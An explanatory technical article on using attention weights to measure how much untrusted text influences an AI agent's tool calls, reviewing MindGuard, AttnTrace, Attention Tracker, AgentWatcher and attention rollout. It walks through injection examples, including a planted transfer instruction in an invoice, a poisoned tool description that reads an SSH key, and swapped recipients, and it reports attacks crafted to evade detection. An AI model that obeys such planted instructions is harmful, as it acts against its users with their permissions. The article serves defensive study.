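# Using attention to measure how much untrusted text influences an AI agent's choice of tool

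## Agents, untrusted text and attention

An AI agent is a large language model with access to software tools, such as functions that search files, send email or pay bills. The model receives a request, calls a tool, reads the output and repeats until the task is complete. Much of the text it reads, such as web pages, incoming mail, product reviews and shared documents, comes from people other than the user. If one of those people writes an instruction into the text, the model may carry it out with the user's permissions. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Several defences use the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between parts of its input, to estimate how strongly the outside text influenced its choice of tool. The software around the model can then allow actions with low estimates and hold back those with high ones.

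In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the developer's instructions. Indirect prompt injection needs no access to the conversation. Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, planted one instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and encoded another in Base64, which turns ordinary text into an unreadable string of characters. Both worked. Such attacks still succeed against strong models, though seldom on any single try. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew the exact action to provoke, so the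 organisers treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

### How an agent's input becomes one sequence

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a defence of the same name, describes how an agent program assembles the text for the model. The developer writes a system message that sets the agent's role and adds a list of tools, each with a name, a signature (the arguments it accepts and their format) and a description in ordinary prose. The user's request comes next. Whenever the model calls a tool, the program runs it and appends the output to the history. Before each new step, the program joins all of this and the model's earlier replies into a single text, and the model processes all of it to produce its next message.

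Special markers separate the parts of the input, but the markers are ordinary tokens. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) traces the vulnerability to the standard transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, which processes all input tokens uniformly and has no component that records who wrote each one. Developers do train models to rank their sources. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order, in which system instructions come first, then the user's, then anything in third-party content. A model trained this way must still infer a passage's rank from the text itself, and an attacker can imitate the wording of a legitimate instruction.

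The program outside the model is better placed to identify untrusted text because it assembled the input and knows where each piece came from. It can mark every untrusted span, meaning every stretch of input from a source the user does not control. The measurements in this field all start from such marks, so errors in the marks carry over into the measurements. Zhong and colleagues found one such error in their own tests, where text they had labelled as the user's contained a possible injection that their defence did not track.

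The model writes its output one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the program selects one, often the one with the highest score, and adds it to the input for the next step. The model writes a tool call in the same way, as a short piece of structured text with the tool's name followed by the arguments. Some programs fix this format tightly. In *Isotope*, an unreviewed open-source prototype with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, the program supplies the brackets and field labels. At one position, called the decision token, it lets the model choose only among four tool names (search, finish, send_email and transfer). The decision token is harder to locate in looser formats, because a tool's name can span several tokens and reasoning the model wrote earlier may already have determined the choice.

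### The invoice and the transfer

Isotope's documentation also gives an example. A user asks an agent to look up the total of the third-quarter invoice and email it to Alice. The agent calls its search tool, which returns the invoice with a total of 42,500 euros. Underneath, someone has written an instruction for the assistant to transfer 42,500 to an outside payment address before doing anything else. The model then reaches a decision token, where it may select send_email, as the user wanted, or transfer.

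If the agent selects the transfer tool, that choice must have come from the note, because the user never mentioned a transfer. This is the simplest form of the attack and the one best suited to measurement at the decision token.

An attacker can also leave the choice of tool alone and change the arguments. Some arguments carry authority, such as the recipient of an email or the recipient and amount of a payment. If the note in the invoice said that all mail to Alice must go through a different address, the agent would still call send_email, as the user asked, but the message would reach the attacker. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has hundreds of test cases in which a planted rule swaps the recipient of an otherwise legitimate message. Conversely, two of Isotope's test cases contain an injected action whose recipient the user did name, for instance a payment to a vendor that appears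 in the request. A check on the arguments would miss these attacks, because the attacker influences only the choice of tool.

The body of the email, by contrast, ought to draw on the invoice, since the user asked for a figure that only the invoice contains. A defence that blocked every call influenced by untrusted text would block the user's task. Isotope therefore places no limit on content, and its documentation acknowledges that, as a result, whoever controls a page controls the summary of that page.

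Measuring only what influenced the tool choice can miss serious attacks. For example, an attacker could add a line to the invoice that falsely "corrects" the total to 45,200. The agent would pick the right tool and write to the right person, but send her the wrong number. Gong and colleagues call attacks of this type near-target prompt injection, because the attacker wants an answer that resembles the legitimate one. They gave models tasks from ten language datasets and allowed three attack attempts per task. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist prompt injection, attacks succeeded on 3.2% of tasks when the attacker wanted a fixed, unrelated answer, and on 36.7% when the attacker wanted a plausible but incorrect one.

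The line between authority and content also depends on the request. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a banking task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a text file, so the payee and amount properly come from a document. In another of its tasks, the user wants to invite a colleague, Dora, whose address is on her website. The user can even let the decision to act depend on outside text, as in Zhong and colleagues' example of an agent that looks up a recipe and then buys whatever special ingredients it calls for. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace agent behaviour, distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it, because a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. Attention is relevant only to influence. Whether that influence was proper depends on what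 the user authorised, which can't be determined from any measurement inside the model.

### How attention carries text to the decision

At each token position, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes what it has computed there so far. An attention head updates the vector at one position using information from that position and those before it. The head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each available position. To score an available token, it multiplies the query and that token's key entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Zhang and colleagues stress that nothing in this formula represents the source of either token. Models also encode the order of tokens, but a token's place in the sequence does not identify its author.

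The head then turns scores into attention weights with the softmax function. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

weight of token j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all available tokens

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The table below shows one head at the decision token of the invoice example, with only four earlier tokens to attend to. The scores and vector lengths are invented for illustration.

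| Earlier token | Source | Score | e^score | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first token of the input | system message | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| "email" | user's request | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| "transfer" | injected note | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| "42,500" | invoice | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The two untrusted tokens together receive 0.12 of the attention. The weights add up to 1, so each one depends on the scores of all the tokens. If the score of "transfer" rose from 1 to 3, its weight would increase from 0.09 to 0.41, and the weight of "email" would fall from 0.24 to 0.15 even though its own score had not changed.

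How much a token contributes depends on both its attention weight and its value vector, which the head computes from the token's position and which holds the content that position sends. The head multiplies the value vector from each available position by its attention weight and adds the products, and the current position receives the sum. A token with a large weight and a short value vector therefore contributes little. The last column of the table gives the size of each contribution but not its direction. Two contributions of equal size can cancel if they point in opposite directions.

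The first row of the table is an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but contributes little content. The first token of the input is often a sink. A common explanation is that the weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so the surplus goes to the sink. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small open model that Isotope uses, the sink took 0.40 of the attention in an average layer and up to 0.62, while its value vectors were only 0.28 times the median length, the figure used in the table. Adding up raw attention by source therefore attributes much of it to the system message, which contains the first token, and understates the shares of the user and the invoice. In the table, the sink receives 64% of the raw attention, but its share falls to 34% when each weight is multiplied by the length of its value vector. The size of the effect varies between models, and Isotope's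 documentation recommends measuring it again for each one.

A model contains many heads, which work in parallel within each layer. The layers run in sequence, and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 of them. At each token position, a layer adds the combined output of its heads to the existing vector. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes the new vector and adds its own output. The vector that builds up from the first layer to the last is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the decision token into scores for the possible tool names.

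Attention is a natural thing to measure because only attention heads move information between positions. An MLP block works on one position at a time, so whatever the invoice contributes to the choice of tool must pass through at least one attention head.

Information from the injected note can reach the decision token in several steps. A head in an early layer can carry it to an intermediate token, perhaps one in the user's request if the request comes after the note, and a head in a late layer can carry it from there to the decision token. The attention weights at the decision token would then be high for a trusted token, even though the information came from the note. Information can also travel through the model's own output, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

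The size of a contribution does not determine its effect either, because MLP blocks and later layers can amplify a small change in the residual stream or cancel a large one. Attention also supplies only part of the stream, and most of what a position holds at a given layer was there before that layer's heads added to it. Isotope measures the length of what the heads add as a share of that length plus the length of the vector they add it to. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this share had a median of 0.19 over the layers, with 0.32 in the first quarter of the network and 0.16 in the last.

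### Why a yes-or-no answer is too coarse

Security engineers use an established technique called taint tracking to follow untrusted data through ordinary software. The system marks data from an untrusted source and everything the program computes from it. If the program adds a marked number to an unmarked one, for example, the sum is also marked. A variable that never receives marked data stays unmarked, and engineers can identify such variables from the source code.

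An agent's language model has no such code to inspect. Every token in the history could in principle affect the next tool call, and softmax gives each available token a weight above zero. Once the context contains any untrusted text, that text could therefore have influenced any later action. In the invoice example, the opening search is clean because no document has yet arrived. The email to Alice and the transfer to the attacker come later, so both carry the mark, and a rule that blocks marked actions blocks both. Zhong and colleagues describe this as a severe case of label creep, in which marks spread until they cover nearly everything. Their own system gives every passage a security label from the start and limits the spread with a screening step. The model's next output inherits only the labels of the passages that this step selects as relevant, and the system hides from the model any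 passage whose label is more restrictive than those labels allow. Moving the yes-or-no mark inside the model does not help by itself, because the mark spreads there too.

Isotope's tests included a rule that refuses every consequential action while untrusted text is in the context. The rule stopped all the attacks, but the agent finished only two of ten harmless tasks, compared with all ten when it had no defence. Ten hand-written tasks are too few for a reliable estimate, but a rule that ignores what the model did with the text will always block some harmless work. A system could ask the user to confirm marked actions instead of refusing them. Zhong and colleagues object that constant requests for confirmation tire users, who then approve them without reading.

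A graded measure shows how much influence untrusted text had, not just whether it had any. If the email to Alice has a low untrusted share at its decision token and the transfer has a high one, a threshold between the two values separates them. When every source is labelled correctly, the absence of a taint mark guarantees that no untrusted text reached the action. A graded measure loses this guarantee, since even a 5% share may be enough to tip a close decision. A graded defence therefore depends on how well its scores separate attacks from harmless actions in tests, and on how closely those tests resemble what real attackers will try.

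### Measures and benchmarks

The attack success rate is the fraction of attack trials in which the attacker's intended action takes place. Studies define a trial differently, which affects the rate. Gong and colleagues count a task as lost if any of three attacks works, so an attack with a 2% chance of success on each independent try would score 5.9%. The rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models on long command-line tasks and found a mean attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the runs and 15.4% when fixed checks did. Their judge did not count a model as compromised if it merely noticed or quoted the injected text. This distinction is a problem for attention-based measures, because a model may attend strongly to an instruction that it then ignores.

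A defence can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, so a second measure is needed. The false-block rate is the fraction of harmless tasks that fail because the defence withheld an action. Isotope counts only tasks that the same agent completed without the defence, which excludes the model's ordinary mistakes. Many papers instead report utility, the fraction of the user's tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack under way.

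Both rates depend on where a defender sets the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a single threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless action, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. For example, if three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two harmless actions score 0.4 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Even when the AUROC is high, a defender can block many more harmless actions than attacks if attacks are rare. If one action in a thousand is an attack, a threshold that catches every attack and blocks 1% of harmless actions will stop about ten harmless actions for each attack.

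Most tests in this field draw on a few public collections. AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues) pairs 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments with attackers' goals to form 629 security cases. After each run, it inspects the state of the environment to check whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Researchers have since enlarged it, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to form 1,054 cases. In each case, the model receives one simulated tool output that already contains the injection. InjecAgent's headline attack success rate excludes invalid responses, so a model that often produces malformed output can look more vulnerable than it would if all its runs were counted.

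In MCPTox, Wang and colleagues wrote malicious instructions into tool descriptions and tested them alongside 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The paper reports 1,348 cases, although its breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497. The average success rate across 20 model settings, all from 2025 or earlier, was 36.5%. The hostile text enters through the system message, together with the descriptions of legitimate tools, and the agent never runs the malicious tool. A measurement that marks only tool outputs as untrusted would count that text as trusted.

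## Reading attention directly from the decision to its sources

The simplest way to estimate how much a source influenced a tool call is to add up the attention weights from the output tokens to that source's tokens. The model already computes these weights as it writes the call, so the measurement takes little extra computation. However, it covers only the last step of each path from a source to the call. If an injected note influences the call through the tokens of the user's request, this method counts that influence as the user's.

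### How much attention the instruction keeps

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes an early measure of this kind, in a setting without tools. A developer gives the model an instruction, such as to judge the attitude of a sentence, followed by data that may contain an injected instruction. For each head, the measure adds up the attention weights from the last token of the prompt, where the model selects its first output token, to all the tokens of the developer's instruction. On Llama3-8B, this sum was much lower in certain heads when the data contained an attack, because attention had moved to the injected instruction, which the paper calls the distraction effect. Attacks with higher success rates drew more attention away from the developer's instruction.

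Most heads do not show the effect clearly, so the method first selects those that do. The authors had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences to serve as harmless data, and made attack data by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. For each head, they calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the attention to the instruction in both sets. They kept a head if

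(harmless mean − k × harmless SD) − (attack mean + k × attack SD) > 0

with k = 4 by default. Suppose a head has a harmless mean of 0.60 with an SD of 0.05, and an attack mean of 0.20 with an SD of 0.04. The first bracket is 0.40 and the second is 0.36, so the head passes. If the harmless SD were 0.07, the first bracket would fall to 0.32 and the head would fail, although the means are as far apart as before.

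The focus score is the average attention to the instruction over the selected heads. The detector rejects an input whose score falls below a threshold. The score does not include attention to the injected text, so a low score means only that attention went somewhere other than the instruction. It could have gone to an attack, harmless data or an attention sink.

Head selection makes a large difference. On a public set of injection prompts from the company deepset, Llama3 reached an AUROC of 0.821 with all its heads and 0.986 with the 0.3% that passed at k = 4. A stricter rule, k = 5, left only 0.1% of the heads, and the AUROC fell to 0.869. Across five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the default rule scored 0.97 to 0.99 on the deepset data and 0.99 to 1.00 on 2,000 inputs from the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark, covering five language tasks and four styles of attack. Prompt-Guard,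 Meta's injection classifier, scored 0.75 and 0.97 on the same two sets.

These figures measure how well the score detects injected text, since an input with an injection counts as an attack whether or not the model obeyed it. The deepset data also contains no developer instructions, so the authors placed the same artificial instruction, "Say xxxxxx", before every prompt. When they compared 14 such instructions, including this one, on a small Qwen model, the AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.979.

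### One score for each source of a tool call

An agent's input contains many sources, not just one instruction and one block of data. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives each source its own score. The system defends against tool poisoning, the attack through tool descriptions that MCPTox tests.

MindGuard represents each tool call as a graph. The sources are the user's query, every available tool (its description and parameters) and the result of every earlier call. The targets are the name of the tool that the agent called and the arguments it passed. An edge connects each source to each target, and its weight measures the attention between them. The target for the name extends beyond the decision token to include everything from the start of the final output, after any written reasoning, to the end of the tool's name, because MindGuard regards these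 opening tokens as a summary of the model's reasoning.

MindGuard scores the tool's name and its arguments separately because the model generates them differently. The model often copies an argument, such as a file path, from its input, which produces strong attention to a few tokens. Its choice of tool depends on the meaning of longer passages, so the attention is weaker and more spread out. In a combined score, the strong attention from copying would hide the weaker attention behind the choice of tool. Separate scores also distinguish an attack that makes the agent call the wrong tool from one that changes the recipient of a legitimate email. A developer could then require that the recipient come from the user without restricting the choice of tool in the same way.

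To compute the edges, MindGuard first combines the attention from all layers and gives the middle ones the most weight. With L layers, layer l counts in proportion to

e^(−(l − L/2)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the bell curve. A layer at a distance of σ from the middle counts 0.61 times as much as the middle layer, and one at twice that distance counts 0.14 times as much. Wang and colleagues justify this with earlier research that associates the middle layers with meaning and inference, the lower ones with syntax and the upper ones with copying.

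The next step removes attention sinks. MindGuard takes the 80 input tokens that receive the most total attention and uses normalised entropy to measure how evenly the output tokens contribute to it. A token's entropy is 1 when every output token contributes equally and 0 when a single one contributes everything. With four output tokens, for example, contributions of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give an entropy of 0.42. If a token's entropy exceeds 0.85, MindGuard treats it as a sink and sets its weights to zero. MindGuard checks entropy because tokens that matter to the call also receive a lot of attention, but mostly from particular output tokens. The filter would still wrongly delete a word of an injected instruction if all the output tokens attended to that word about equally.

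Finally, MindGuard squares the remaining weights between a source and a target and adds up the squares. Squaring favours a few strong links over many weak ones. A hundred weights of 0.01 and two weights of 0.5 both add up to 1, but their squares add up to 0.01 and 0.5 respectively. Without squaring, a long tool description could get a high score just because it contains hundreds of tokens with tiny weights. However, squaring also means that real influence spread thinly over many tokens adds almost nothing to the score.

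### The Anomaly Influence Ratio

The edge weights vary with the number of tools and the length of their descriptions, so one fixed limit would not suit every agent. MindGuard therefore compares each tool that the agent did not call with the two sources that should have shaped the call:

ratio of an uncalled tool = its weight / (weight of the user's query + weight of the called tool)

MindGuard computes this measure, the Anomaly Influence Ratio, separately for the name and the arguments. If either value exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the call and identifies the uncalled tool as the source of the attack.

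In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a new directory, but a poisoned tool description tells the model to read the user's private SSH key first, and the agent calls ReadFile. The table shows invented attention weights for this case, all from a single output token. It also includes a calendar tool with a long, harmless description for comparison.

| Source | Attention weights | Sum | Sum of squares | Ratio using sums | Ratio using squares |
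|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's query | one of 0.10, ten of 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.0110 | | |
| ReadFile (called) | one of 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | | |
| Poisoned tool (not called) | two of 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.0450 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Calendar tool (not called) | one hundred of 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

With squares, the poisoned tool's ratio is 0.0450 / (0.0110 + 0.0400) = 0.88. The calendar tool's ratio is almost zero, but it would be 0.50 with plain sums. The ratio can exceed 1, because an uncalled tool may receive more attention than the query and the called tool together.

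The ratio treats the called tool's own description as a legitimate influence, so it would not detect an attack that persuades the agent to call the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues exclude this case, arguing that ordinary permission systems can stop an untrusted tool from doing anything dangerous.

MindGuard also computes the ratio only for tools, even though the graph includes the results of earlier calls. In the invoice example, the injected note would have an edge to the transfer call, but MindGuard would compute no ratio for the note and raise no alarm. A developer could apply the same formula to results but would have to test the thresholds again, because the description of an uncalled tool should rarely influence a call, whereas an invoice should strongly influence an email that reports its total.

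### How well the ratio separates attacks from normal calls

Wang and colleagues took their attacks from the MCPTox benchmark and placed each malicious tool at a random position among the legitimate ones. They counted a call as poisoned if the model carried out the hidden instruction. They compared these calls with MCPTox calls in which the model ignored the poisoned description, and with calls from ToolACE, a dataset of tool-use tasks without malicious text. They tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with and without written reasoning, Phi-4 with reasoning, and Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B without it.

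The AUROC ranged from 0.971 to 0.999 against clean calls and from 0.908 to 0.991 in the harder comparison, against calls that ignored a poisoned description. The paper's main measure is average precision, which summarises the fraction of alarms that are real attacks across all thresholds. It ranged from 94.4% to 99.4% against clean calls, which is the range in the abstract, and from 81.6% to 98.1% against calls that ignored a poisoned description.

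Average precision depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test set. In the harder comparison, attacks made up 77% of the calls for Phi-4 and 13% for Mistral-7B. Phi-4 had the higher average precision (96.8% against 81.6%) but the lower AUROC (0.908 against 0.947). Attacks on a deployed agent would probably be much rarer than in either set, so the rates at particular thresholds are more useful. The table gives these rates for Qwen3-8B without reasoning, based on 68 attacks, 744 calls that ignored a poisoned description and 479 clean calls.

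| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms, poisoned description ignored | False alarms, clean calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

At every threshold, the false-alarm rate was higher when a poisoned description was present, even though the model had ignored it. The ratio therefore seems to respond partly to the presence of malicious text, not only to its effect on the call. A high ratio alone does not establish that the tool changed the decision, though an operator might still welcome the alarm, since it usually identifies a tool that should be removed.

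Counting only the attacks it detected, MindGuard identified the right tool in 95.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Less direct attacks produced lower ratios. Wang and colleagues describe two, both against Qwen3-8B with reasoning. The first was an instruction to delete an email permanently before marking it as read, and the resulting call had a ratio of 0.51. The second was an instruction to add 25 to the longitude of a driving destination, and the ratio was 0.38. The authors point out that both values are still higher than those of clean calls, but a threshold of 0.7 would miss both attacks. A threshold of 0.3 would catch them, but on this model it also flagged 8.2% of clean calls and 30.0% of calls in which the model had ignored a poisoned description. The authors give only two examples because they found that such covert instructions rarely succeeded.

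The sink filter was the most important component. Without it, average precision on Qwen3-8B fell by 36%. A simpler filter that deleted the most-attended tokens without checking their entropy caused an equally large fall on that model, probably because it also removed tokens that mattered to the call. The simpler filter made little difference on Phi-4 or on Qwen3-8B with reasoning. Replacing squares with plain sums lowered performance on every model, and merging the name with the arguments lowered average precision on Qwen3-8B by 7%. The exact settings mattered less, and results stayed stable when the filter examined anywhere from 25 to 200 tokens.

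Unlike Attention Tracker, MindGuard does not select heads. Wang and colleagues argue that developers would have to repeat the selection whenever they changed or fine-tuned the model, and that an attacker might influence the decision through heads that nobody monitors. Hung and colleagues' results show that selecting heads can help, but their method has no sink filter, so the two sets of results do not settle which approach is better. In MindGuard's own comparison, Attention Tracker was worse than MindGuard at detecting poisoned tools. Wang and colleagues also considered attention rollout, which follows attention through the layers, but rejected it because it tended to mask the signs of an attack. They give no figures for that effect.

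MindGuard adds less than a second to each call and needs no extra model calls, but it does need access to the model's attention weights. The paper does not test attackers who try to keep their ratio low. It argues that they would struggle to take over a call without drawing the model's attention. Its formal guarantee limits only the measured weights, not the actual influence.

### Finding the responsible passage in a long document

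An agent may read tens of thousands of words before it acts, and an injected instruction may be only a sentence or two. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) locates such text after someone has noticed a malicious output. It splits the context into passages, typically of 100 words, and runs the model on the task instruction, the context and the finished output together. For each context token, it averages the attention the token receives from all output tokens across every head and layer.

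AttnTrace averages only the five highest of these values in each passage. Averaging over every token works poorly because attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, often punctuation marks, and the rest dilute the average. Suppose a malicious passage has 100 tokens, five with a value of 0.01 and 95 with a value of 0.0001, while every token in a harmless passage has a value of 0.0006. Both passages average about 0.0006 overall, but the averages of their five highest values are 0.01 for the malicious passage and 0.0006 for the harmless one.

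MindGuard deletes heavily attended tokens if they receive attention evenly, whereas AttnTrace relies on them. AttnTrace suggests that the model may use punctuation to collect information about the preceding sentence, in which case attention to a full stop is evidence about the whole sentence. A sink at the start of the input has no earlier text to collect, so this explanation would not apply to it. A filter that removes every sink may therefore discard useful information, but neither paper tests the other's approach to these tokens.

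AttnTrace's second refinement deals with attackers who plant several passages for the same purpose. These passages compete for attention, so each gets a lower score than it would alone. If m tokens had identical key vectors, they would have identical attention scores, and none could receive more than 1/m of the attention. The authors extend this to tokens that are merely similar. In one head, the largest weight among m such tokens is at most

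1 / (1 + (m − 1) × e^(−‖q‖ × √(2mλ/d)))

Here ‖q‖ is the length of the query vector, d is the number of entries in each vector, and λ measures how much the key vectors vary in the direction where they differ most. When λ is zero, the formula reduces to 1/m. When the key vectors differ a lot, the limit is close to 1, so it rules out little. In a test on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the largest weight on a planted token did fall as the number of planted passages grew and the context length stayed the same.

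To reduce this competition, AttnTrace draws a random 40% of the passages, scores them without the others, and does this 30 times. A passage's final score is its total over all the draws divided by 30, counting zero for each draw that left it out. If an attacker planted five passages, a typical draw contains two of them, so each competes with one other instead of four.

The AttnTrace paper tests its method with Llama-3.1-8B on two types of attack. The first hid instructions in documents that averaged more than 10,000 words. The second planted passages with false information in a database that the model searched. Each method picked five passages as most responsible for the output. Precision is the fraction of these that were malicious, and the ranges in the table cover three datasets for each type of attack.

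| Method | Precision, hidden instructions | Precision, false information | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of attention | 0.72–0.81 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.7–3.3 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94–0.98 | 0.74–0.87 | 1.8–5.4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–645 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 | 6–44 |

The second row is a test that doesn't use attention but gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely it is to produce the same output. TracLLM, an earlier system, searches through many combinations of passages. AttnTrace clearly improved on the plain average and was much faster than TracLLM. For hidden instructions, however, testing each passage on its own was almost as accurate as AttnTrace and about five to eight times faster. Attention had a clearer advantage for false information. The AttnTrace paper also notes that testing single passages can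 fail when several passages only have an effect together.

The passages that AttnTrace identified were usually the ones that influenced the output. In tests with three planted copies of an instruction, six styles of attack succeeded 57% to 86% of the time. Removing the five highest-scoring passages reduced the rate to between 1% and 3%.

Narrowing a long context in this way also helped Attention Tracker. On one dataset of long documents, its AUROC against a basic injected instruction was only 0.70. The AUROC rose to 0.95 when Wang and colleagues gave it just the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest. The fraction of attacks it missed fell from 64% to 21%, and its false alarm rate fell from 13% to 6%. Against some other attacks, such as those that begin by telling the model to ignore its instructions, Attention Tracker already had an AUROC of 1.0 on the full documents.

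AttnTrace also reports an attack on its own method, which used an automatic search to find extra words that would make a malicious passage succeed while drawing as little attention as possible. To make this easier for the attacker, the defender read the attention of only one layer. The attacks succeeded in at least 94% of trials, but AttnTrace still identified the malicious passage every time. This is better evidence than MindGuard's argument, but it covers only one search method and a single planted passage at the end of the context. AttnTrace did less well when an instruction was split into four pieces and scattered through a document, with precision between 0.78 and 0.84.

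### Using attention to choose what a monitor reads

AttnTrace takes roughly 10 to 20 seconds per output on one processor, so it suits an investigation better than a check before every tool call. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's actions before they take effect, using a version of the method that needs less computation. Like AttnTrace, it averages attention from the action to each context token over all heads and layers, but it runs the model only once. It then slides a ten-token window along the context to find the position with the highest average. It keeps this window, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it, and repeats the process until it has three separate stretches of text. The sliding window is less likely than fixed passages to cut an injected instruction in half.

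AgentWatcher uses attention to select text, but not to decide whether to block the action. It passes the selected text to a second language model, along with the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. This monitor gives a short explanation and a verdict. It is instructed to report an injection even if the agent's action was correct, so the verdict is about whether the text contains an injection, not whether the text influenced the agent.

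On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AgentWatcher reduced the success rate of two attacks from 22% each to 1% and 0%. Utility without attacks fell from 73% to 71%. Each check took about eight seconds, so the authors recommend using it only for risky actions.

Most of this protection came from the monitor. When the authors skipped the attention step and gave the monitor the whole context, the two attack success rates were again 1% and 0%, and utility was 70%. Attention made more difference on some of the long documents. In a code-completion dataset, for example, 10% of direct attacks succeeded when the monitor read everything and 3% when it read only the selected text. On two other datasets, of government reports and news articles, selecting the text did not change the success rate of direct attacks.

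## Tracing influence through the layers

Direct measures such as MindGuard and AttnTrace miss influence that reaches the decision token through other tokens. In the invoice example, the program writes brackets and a field label just before the decision token. By the middle layers, these trusted tokens may hold content from the injected note, and a direct measure would count that content's influence as the program's.

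A propagation model tracks content through every layer. It first assigns each input token to its source, then calculates at each layer how much of each source has reached each position. The result at the decision token is the estimate of influence.

### Where raw attention loses track of the input

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how quickly attention weights lose their connection to the input. They trained a small transformer, with six layers of eight heads, to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must agree with "key". The model was right 96% of the time.

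In each of 2,000 sentences, the authors replaced one token at a time with a blank and ranked the tokens by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. They compared that ranking with the ranking by attention, measured from the position whose final vector the classifier uses. The table shows the average correlation between the two rankings at each layer for raw attention and for the two methods they proposed, rollout and flow. A value of 1 means the rankings agree exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

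| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the first layer, each position holds only its own token, so attention to a position is attention to that token. From the second layer on, raw attention is only weakly related to which tokens mattered. The results varied a lot between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.39 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.24 for rollout.

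### Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention rollout treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that moves from one position to another. It first averages the heads of a layer into one table of weights, W, in which each row lists the weights that one position gives to all the others. It then accounts for the residual stream, which carries forward whatever a position already held:

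A = 0.5 × W + 0.5 × I

Here I is the identity matrix, which links each position only to itself. Half of each position's new content therefore comes from attention and half from its own content in the previous layer. Multiplying the A matrices of successive layers gives the total weight from each input token to each final position. The calculation multiplies the weights along each path between the two and adds up the results for all paths.

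Suppose a decision token in one layer gives a weight of 0.6 to a bracket and 0.4 to a field label. In the layer before, the bracket gave 0.3 to the injected note and 0.7 to the user's request, while the label gave 0.9 to the note and 0.1 to the request. Leaving out the residual stream for simplicity, the note's share at the decision token is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the request's share is 0.46. Measuring only the decision token's direct attention would have given the note a share of zero.

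Attention flow uses the same network of links but treats each weight as a capacity. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity link, and paths that share a link must divide its capacity. A source's score is the largest total flow that can pass between it and the decision token. In the example, the note scores 0.7, with 0.3 passing through the bracket and 0.4 through the label. The request also scores 0.7, with 0.6 through the bracket and 0.1 through the label. These scores add up to 1.4 because the method calculates each source's flow as if it were the only source, so they are not shares of a total. Here the two sources get equal flow scores, although rollout gives them different ones.

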